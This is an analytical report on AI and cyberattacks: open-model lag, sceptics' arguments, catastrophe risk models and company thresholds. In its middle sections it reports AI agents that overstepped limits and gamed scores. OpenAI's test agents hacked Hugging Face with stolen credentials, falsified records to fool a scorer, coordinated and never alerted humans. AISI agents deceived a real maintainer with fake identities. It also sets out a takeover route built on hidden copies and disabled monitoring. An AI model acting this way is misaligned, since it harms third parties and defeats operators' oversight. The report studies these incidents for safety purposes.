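Anthropic could ban the Chinese group because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can ban them or recall their copies, and they can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

How long a company's safeguards can keep a given level of hacking skill from attackers therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks and on AISI's simulated networks, including The Last Ones.

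| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Price of a 100-million-token run | About $46 | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but this was hardly a barrier because AISI just asked again.

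The estimate is based on two models and describes the better one. DeepSeek's model did worse on The Last Ones than a lag of 4 to 7 months would suggest. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

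The estimate also predates any open model's attempt to match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI says the estimate doesn't predict whether one will. If the lag did hold, open models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would reach that of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Defenders would have the few months before open models caught up to find and fix the vulnerabilities that closed models can find.

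The autumn attackers didn't need the best models. Martin reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of their attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models, which makes it harder for the companies that run those models to know whom to ban. Attackers can therefore get around safeguards on closed models even before an open model is as capable.

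### Whether the threat is overstated

The criminologist Jonathan Lusthaus sees two camps in most arguments about AI, the "hype merchants" and the sceptics. *Mythical Threats* (Lusthaus, 2026) gives the example of the release of Mythos Preview, when finance ministers worried about the banking system while sceptical experts questioned whether the model mattered much.

Writing for CSIS, Lim makes a more detailed case for calm, calling fears of autonomous AI attacks understandable but misplaced because AI mostly speeds up what attackers already do. In Lim's account, states only refine abilities they already had. Unskilled criminals gain less than people fear, because they can't recognise mistakes in AI-written code, and malicious AI tools that sell for as little as $300 often produce faulty work. Moderately skilled groups with limited staff gain the most. Lim concludes that governments should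 strengthen ordinary defences rather than base policy on the prospect of AI attacking critical infrastructure with zero-days.

Lim's analysis came out before the autumn rise, and the NCSC's finding of old weaknesses and familiar tools supports Lim's main point about methods. But Lim also expected AI to change the threat more incrementally than the headlines suggested, and a fivefold jump in Japan's daily reports is hard to call incremental, even if AI caused only part of it.

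The usual reply to the sceptics is that harm lags behind capability, because attackers need time to learn of a new ability, build software around it and get it cheaply. The record fits this fairly well. On the hardest of Irregular's private puzzles, models' success rate rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Widespread attacks followed roughly a year later, after cheap open models had improved and somebody had released a convenient tool. As late as 3 November 2026, British officials said that exploitation had not yet risen in line with the surge in new vulnerabilities, though the NCSC's chief executive warned in a speech of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

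This reply can explain away any quiet period, however long, so it needs a deadline. If the lag from skill to widespread misuse is about a year, then original exploits of the kind GPT-6 Astra wrote in September 2026 should be appearing in many real attacks by late 2027. If open models have matched Astra by then and attackers are still getting in mainly through forgotten keys and old flaws, the sceptics will have the stronger argument.

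## AI agents that hacked beyond their assigned task

In the attacks described so far, people chose the targets. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The break-in is the best-documented case of AI agents hacking against their operators' wishes, so it bears directly on the loss-of-control claim.

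### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a vulnerability it has been given. Each agent was meant to work alone, and some ran for days. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

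Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that an agent stuck on an impossible task had left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

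Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without doing the hacking. OpenAI wasn't checking how they got their flags, so they could have submitted them and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a judge that does check, and they assumed that OpenAI was using one, so they spent days trying to get past it. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and find out how the scorer worked.

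These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents targeted the company's private data because it might include records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

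Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Several of OpenAI's controls had failed, both those meant to isolate the agents and those meant to raise the alarm. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

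### The models and the limits of the investigation

An unreleased prototype powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The prototype was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. OpenAI was already selling Sol but had switched off its hacking filters for the test. The percentages don't show which model was more likely to join in, because they also depend on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched.

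Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 logs that included the agents' written reasoning. They could not run the prototype themselves because OpenAI had locked it away. They agreed with OpenAI to leave out some important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say the report points out any removals that were important to their conclusions.

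The logs were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators warn that these analysis agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The outline of events is fairly secure because OpenAI's own report describes much the same sequence, but figures about the agents' motives are less certain.

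### The agents' judgement

The agents knew they weren't supposed to attack Hugging Face. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Others raised ethical doubts, which rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked account because that would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that proposed the email obeyed, though both were taking part in the break-in with hundreds of others.

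No agent alerted a person. When the investigators searched all the logs, they found only three to six agents that had even considered it.

The agents' practical judgement was mixed too. They divided up the work, set rules for shared equipment, and invented a way to sign messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. A single coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But agents also made confident predictions from two or three observations, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. The agents broke into a real company seeking information they didn't need, which gives some support to the view that strategy is a separate skill from hacking.

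### Score-seeking

One reading is that the agents were score-seeking, meaning that they pursued a high mark from whatever was grading the current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. Such a system has no secret long-term plan. A post on Redwood Research's blog argued for this reading soon after the incident, and the evidence published since mostly supports it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons for joining.

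| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer was the more important target, because many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score.

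How the agents hid their actions also fits the view that they were seeking a high score. About 7% of the logs contained falsified entries, apparently small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. The agents often thought about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. An AI with a secret long-term plan would have had good reason to worry about the people who could shut it down.

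OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and scored well. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the prototype.

Score-seeking doesn't easily explain why some agents made sacrifices for others. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn about the scorer. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and that the habit spread to unofficial channels.

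This cooperation matters because AI companies rely partly on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor that seeks only a high score should report misconduct if reporting raises its score, but one inclined to protect its peers might not. The July agents' silence is a bad sign, but they hadn't been assigned to monitor anything, so it isn't conclusive evidence of how they would behave as monitors.

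The post on Redwood's blog argued that score-seeking could still lead to an AI takeover, because the surest way for a much more capable model to get a high score might be to take control from the people who award it. Training against the cheating that people notice could also leave undetected kinds in place.

### Whether the incident was halfway to a takeover

Cotra was more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Earlier, a single agent had typically edited a test or looked at an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of the agents that started them.

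The takeover Cotra describes would start inside an AI company. Agents would keep hidden copies of themselves running on the company's computers and disable whatever might detect them. As the company built better models, those models would join the group, and the company would hand over more and more of its work to them. Eventually the group would control the company, when governments and armed forces might depend on its AI. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

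"Halfway" is an impression, and it depends heavily on which part of the route one considers. The agents advanced a lot in scale and cooperation but hardly at all in hiding from people, and Cotra accepts that they weren't really trying to hide. They also didn't have to survive for months against people who could cut their power. But these agents were conspicuous because their aim didn't require them to deceive people, so future agents with a different aim might be much harder to notice.

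In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the mild outcome should not reassure people. Other commentators did find it reassuring, a view he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen. Alexander says a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a slight cough shouldn't conclude that the cancer is slight. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which he justifies by pointing to AI's steady improvement. The lack of damage at Hugging Face is also better evidence of the agents' goals than of their capabilities, since wrecking the servers would not have improved their scores.

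An unnamed reader of the Redwood Research post made the better objection that the incident showed extreme pursuit of a goal in one hacking test, under unusually permissive conditions. It did not establish that the models had an aim that persisted across contexts, let alone a lasting drive for power. Even score-seeking was only inferred from the models' behaviour, and the account of how it could lead to takeover was coherent but not proved by the incident.

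The reader wrote before the August reports, which settled some of the facts, such as which model did most of the hacking. The reports don't resolve the main objection or demonstrate a drive for power. But they make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a product of a single test, because OpenAI found earlier signs of it in other work. AISI also had its own incident.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

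On 28 July, about two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. This difference may partly reflect the fact that the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

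In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it, and only narrowly.

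AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

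AISI published the instructions it had given the agents, and the security expert Bruce Schneier concluded from them that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) compares the models to a genie. The loophole explanation is plausible for AISI's case but fits OpenAI's poorly, because the instructions there told each agent to use only its assigned vulnerability and many agents acknowledged that they were out of bounds. Even if it's right about AISI's case, it isn't very comforting, because people who give instructions leave most prohibitions unsaid. Someone who hires a professional to test a network doesn't expect to have to forbid conning strangers.

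### Unauthorised hacking during ordinary tasks

OpenAI traced the message boards to training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to break through to the internet. On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking any agent that found it to upload it. By 26 May, agents had got through to the internet, partly by using information they had left for one another.

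In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored the computer it was running on, gave itself full control of it and changed the time that way. It received a good mark, which would have encouraged it to do the same again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs for the prototype.

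The reader who objected to the Redwood Research post gives two further examples from OpenAI's earlier disclosures. In one, a model that was trying to improve a small language model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in the software that confined it and then posted publicly on GitHub. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to keep an ordinary data-processing job running when it searched hidden stores of login details and moved some of those details between machines without permission. OpenAI said that such behaviour was rare and might not carry over from internal use to its public products.

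In most of these cases, the agent met an obstacle that it had no permitted way around. An ordinary user could easily create such an obstacle by accident, with a broken link or an expired password. The user might never have asked for hacking and might not find out that it happened.

### What hacking skill contributed

The agents needed considerable hacking skill to break into Hugging Face. They found and exploited zero-days, and unlike AISI's undefended ranges, the target was a working company whose staff could respond. The spreadsheet agent in May was also willing to break out to finish its task, but it lacked the skill to succeed and only left a stray file.

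Impossible tasks seem to have been a major reason why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as one that a model has solved. The agents' skill doesn't explain the attack, because an agent with a solvable task could use the same skill to hack its assigned target instead.

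OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on its task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. Some of the agents had far larger budgets than any customer can buy.

The agents then shared their discoveries. One agent found the login details, another got its own commands to run on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others could build on both. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They are less sure how much of the coordination was useful, since some of it seems to have been a distraction.

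The best evidence that skill was not enough comes from a later experiment in which OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks and measured how often they attacked systems outside the task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. Changing the instructions should leave a model about as good at hacking, so most of the difference must come from what it was inclined to do. The results were preliminary and presumably came from models other than the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would cut 700 attackers to seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to start the others attacking.

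Hacking skill made these attacks possible, but the agents used it because of aims learned in training, impossible tasks and persistence. A narrow hacking system such as Mayhem might have found some of the same flaws, but it could not have read the ExploitGym paper, taken a judge into account, recruited volunteers or split the work among hundreds of others. The agent in AISI's case relied heavily on deceiving people, which is even further from what CTF tasks measure.

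In both incidents the operators could stop the agents once they noticed them, so neither was a loss of control in the strict sense. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour. OpenAI ended its ExploitGym runs on 20 July and by 23 July had reported shutting down work with the prototype's model family. But on 19 July other agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's research systems, some of them using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI removed the agents and began rebuilding the systems they had reached.

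## From break-ins to catastrophe: past damage, risk models and official thresholds

Taking control of a network does not by itself harm many people. The misuse claim holds only if the intrusion also kills or gravely injures thousands, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the most destructive single cyberattacks have fallen well short of that, for reasons that AI may only partly change.

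### What the worst attacks have cost

NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, began on 27 June 2017. Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Once inside a company, the program spread between machines without human help, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Damage in the "hundreds of billions" would be at least 20 times as large.

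NotPetya destroyed data at the shipping company Maersk but did not damage its ships or cranes. The company lost up to $300 million. Its staff rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They were lucky that a power cut in Ghana had kept one server offline during the attack, because it held the only surviving copy of the records that control who can log in to what. Employees worked by hand during the rebuild, and the company still moved about 80% of its usual volume.

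The attacks on Ukraine's power grid came closer to physical harm. In December 2015, hackers who had been inside the networks of three regional power companies for months took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and jammed a call centre's phone lines, but crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

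The second attack may have been meant to do much more damage. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect grid equipment from dangerous currents. Crews rushing to restore power might then have damaged the equipment. That part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake. If Slowik is right, the outage was short partly because of this mistake, which an AI that checks code well could have helped the attackers avoid.

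### Whether cyberattacks alone can be catastrophic

Several scholars of conflict think these modest results are typical. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that cyberattacks are sabotage, espionage or subversion, and that none had yet been an act of war. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that victims can usually repair the damage, so attackers gain little that lasts unless they also use physical force. This argument is strong as an explanation of why governments rarely win anything by hacking, but weaker when applied to an attacker who wants only to cause damage or doesn't care what happens afterwards.

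Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why attackers keep falling short. Hackers depend on secret access to someone else's system and have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Working faster or aiming for a larger effect makes it more likely that the victim notices or the attack goes wrong. The 2015 grid attackers kept control, but spent months preparing for an outage of a few hours. NotPetya was fast and intense, but its makers lost control of it and it spread around the world, including back into Russia.

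The usual reply is that these limits come from a shortage of skilled people. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders have long relied on this shortage without admitting it. Tailored attacks took so much expert work that criminals kept them for a few rich targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. An AI agent could study each victim's documents and systems and tailor the attack at almost no extra cost, so it could make a profit even if it failed most of the time. They also warn that breaches could spread through connected systems faster than people can respond.

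AI would probably ease Maschmeyer's trade-off without removing it. Preparing an attack might take days instead of months, and better testing might give attackers more control over what they release. Stealth may be harder to improve, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor.

Many small attacks could add up to a very large loss. But the attackers Zhuo and colleagues have in mind want money, so they have good reason not to ruin the economy they live off. A ransomware attack on a small company costs the victim about $815,000, by an estimate explained below, and it would take about 245,000 such attacks to reach $200 billion. Yet some estimates already put the yearly cost of all cybercrime in the hundreds of billions. If OpenAI's threshold can include losses spread over many separate attacks, AI could cross it by doubling ordinary cybercrime, without any single dramatic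 event. Mass deaths, however, would require an attack on something like a power grid, a water supply or a group of hospitals, and the harm would have to outlast the repairs.

Some attackers also hold back. A state that could black out much of another country has to expect retaliation. AI doesn't change that for states, but it could give similar abilities to groups with less to lose.

### Which steps AI might make cheaper

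If skilled labour is the main limit, it matters which parts of an attack use the most of it. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's threat analysts had collected these records, which included activity by government-linked hackers from over 20 countries. The researchers chose seven typical attack chains, favouring those that were common, did serious damage and looked likely to benefit from AI.

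The seven are phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting), and zero-day attacks. For each chain the team looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually struggle. They judged a stage's difficulty by the time, labour and expert knowledge it takes and by how hard it is to repeat against many targets. In a zero-day attack, for example, the attacker has to find a flaw, build a reliable exploit, keep the flaw secret and strike before the maintainers fix it. AI could clearly help with the first two steps, but it is less obvious how it would help keep the flaw secret.

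Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, evaluators could track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, updating the basket as attackers change their methods.

How much AI lowers the cost of an attack depends on every stage, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $60,000 spent on finding and exploiting a flaw, $10,000 on scouting, and $30,000 on staying hidden and running the operation. If AI cuts the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw by 95%, the attack still costs $43,000, so making that stage twenty times cheaper makes the whole attack only 2.3 times cheaper. To make the attack ten times cheaper, AI would have to cut costs in nearly all of the work.

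The team also wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far out of date, solved 12 of them. It did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, solving 40%, and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities, solving about 6%. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse pattern, with perfect scores on exploitation and about half marks on evasion, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues thought the evasion tasks were easier for Gemini partly because they didn't need long sequences of exact commands. Later models handle such sequences well. An assessment of which stage is the bottleneck can evidently go out of date within a year or two.

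The 12,000 attempts cover only what people tried to do with the AI of the time, much of it research, scripting and drafting emails. They leave out attacks that nobody attempted because the models weren't good enough, and those may matter most for catastrophe.

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Cheaper attacks do not necessarily mean more harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that benchmark scores do not measure risk, and proposes a way to estimate risk from them. Its companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, is the fullest attempt to do this for hacking. It covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each one, expected yearly harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes, the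 chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

The paper examines one scenario in detail, in which criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The starting figures are for attackers who get no real help from AI.

| Input | Best estimate | Low to high | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Industry counts and a chain of assumed shares |
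| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Estimated staff time and past numbers of victims |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | – | Estimated chances for each step, multiplied |
| Average ransom paid | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Surveys, assuming 30% of victims pay |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Surveys of victims |

Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000, of which 6.4%, or 128, succeed. If each success causes roughly $0.8 million in harm, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

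The figure of ten groups shows how much guesswork the table contains. The team assumed there are about 700 ransomware crews and that 200 of them are the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this kind, that 40% of that subset both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups still left break in through a software flaw. That comes to about nine, which the team rounded to ten. Some of the percentages draw on survey data, but the surveys disagree badly. Depending on the source, 30% to 96% of ransomware attacks involve data theft.

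If every listed input is at its low value and the success rate stays at 6.4%, the yearly harm is under $2 million. If every input is at its high value, it is about $2.4 billion. Neither extreme is likely, since all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of ten even before accounting for AI.

To add AI, the team showed experts tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities, and asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study that did the same for a single step of an attack. The experts' answers are the only link between the score and the harm, and they are all guesses, because nobody has data on how many more gangs take up ransomware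 when a model can solve harder tasks.

The team approached 43 human experts, nine of whom gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. Both groups answered the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

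The benchmark tasks also match the inputs only loosely. The team used Cybench to predict how ransom negotiations would go, because it includes cryptography tasks and ransomware encrypts files. But a model that is good at breaking ciphers may be no better at pressuring a victim to pay. The team acknowledges that neither benchmark suits this step.

For a model that can solve every task, the simulated experts' most likely number of groups rises from 10 to about 18, which on its own would raise the yearly harm from $102 million to about $180 million. Their estimates for several steps of the attack also rise. The paper presents its results as illustrations and reasonably advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but the exercise still lets critics see which guess they disagree with. The results can also be partly checked. A fully solved Cybench was hypothetical in December 2025, and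 Mythos Preview got there four months later, so ransomware losses should be climbing if the experts were right and criminals can use models that good.

The nine scenarios offer little evidence about catastrophe. In the largest, a state wants to be able to switch off a big part of the US power grid, but it aims for losses in the billions and tries to avoid all-out retaliation. The team measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, so the results don't count deaths separately. The team also acknowledges that asking experts for average damage is a poor way to capture rare disasters. The models can't be used to estimate the chance of a $200 billion attack.

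### When defenders gain from the same skill

The SaferAI team left out improvements in defence because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. Many people instead expect AI to help defenders more, because a software company has the source code, can search it before release, and can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Searching first should be decisive if a model can find nearly all the flaws.

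How well this works depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and the defender's model finds 80, which are then fixed. An attacker whose model finds the same 80 has nothing left to exploit. But if each search has an independent 80% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker finds on average 16 of the remaining 20, and may need only one. In the curl project, one company's tool found six flaws soon after two leading models had found no further flaws, which suggests that real searches fall somewhere between these two cases.

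Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while, because they can study the fix to find the flaw. A 2023 report by two British agencies, cited in the SaferAI-led paper, found that in most cases criminals could get an exploit within a week of a fix's release. About 10% of devices might still lack the fix four months later. AI probably makes this worse, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models start from the fix.

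Defenders gain most where one organisation controls the software and can update every copy quickly, as with a web browser, and least where updates are slow or nobody is responsible for them. Industrial equipment may run for decades, and an operator may have to stop a plant to update it. Volunteer maintainers already have a large backlog of flaws found by AI. Power and water companies rely on a lot of old equipment, so the systems most likely to matter in a catastrophe are among the slowest to benefit.

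The four to seven months before open models catch up may also be too short. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If maintainers take two months to fix a flaw that a closed model finds today, and a tenth of devices go without the fix for another four months, many of those devices will still be exposed when attackers can download an equally good model.

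Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders have to build their own hacking agents, since refusals and filters can't stop someone who runs an open model. They would confine the agents to audited cyber ranges and transfer what the agents learn to systems built only for defence. They seem right that defenders need to search first. The plan for defence-only systems is less convincing, because training on a few hundred examples taught small models a good deal of hacking, and somebody could train a "defensive" model the same way.

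### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before these arguments are settled. Most use rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will take these precautions". A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

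OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. After reaching this conclusion about Astra, OpenAI stopped internal work with the model that did not meet new security rules, tightened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring its reasoning during training and testing so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

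On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. Besides benchmark results, OpenAI described an assessment in which experts worked with Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It built a complete attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

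This is impressive, but one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. The definition also does not say how strong a target's defences must be to count as hardened, and Irregular had concluded that Astra could not yet break fully hardened targets. Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, is better evidence for the second condition, because the models received one broad goal and had to work out their own route. AISI says the result supports the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A strict reader could still object, because the network had no active defenders and lacked one standard protection. The rating looks justified as a precaution, since wrongly treating a model as Critical would cause only some delay and inconvenience.

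OpenAI launched the model on 3 September despite the rating, but the rating changed the terms of the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

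OpenAI therefore had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, and the definition of Critical does not help with that judgement. The company considered two routes to severe harm: misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. But OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and investigates suspicious accounts.

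OpenAI tested models for unauthorised action in a setup based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with tempting ways to attack the surrounding systems. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, though Astra might behave differently in a situation less like the one OpenAI had just been trying to prevent.

The SaferAI team makes the more basic objection that thresholds of this kind measure what a model can do, not the expected harm, so nobody can calculate how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The objection is correct, but the team's own estimates are still too uncertain for those calculations, so a company that abandoned thresholds today would have little to replace them with.

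### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to its cost analysis. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework included a warning level for models that make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper overall. In the invented example above, a model that made exploits twenty times cheaper would not reach that level by itself. A rule about cost fits how attackers make decisions, but it is hard to apply because their budgets aren't public. Rodriguez and colleagues say that DeepMind then develops safeguards, tests how well they resist attack, and makes a case that the remaining risk is acceptable, based on the likelihood and severity of misuse. It repeats the assessment as models and attackers change.

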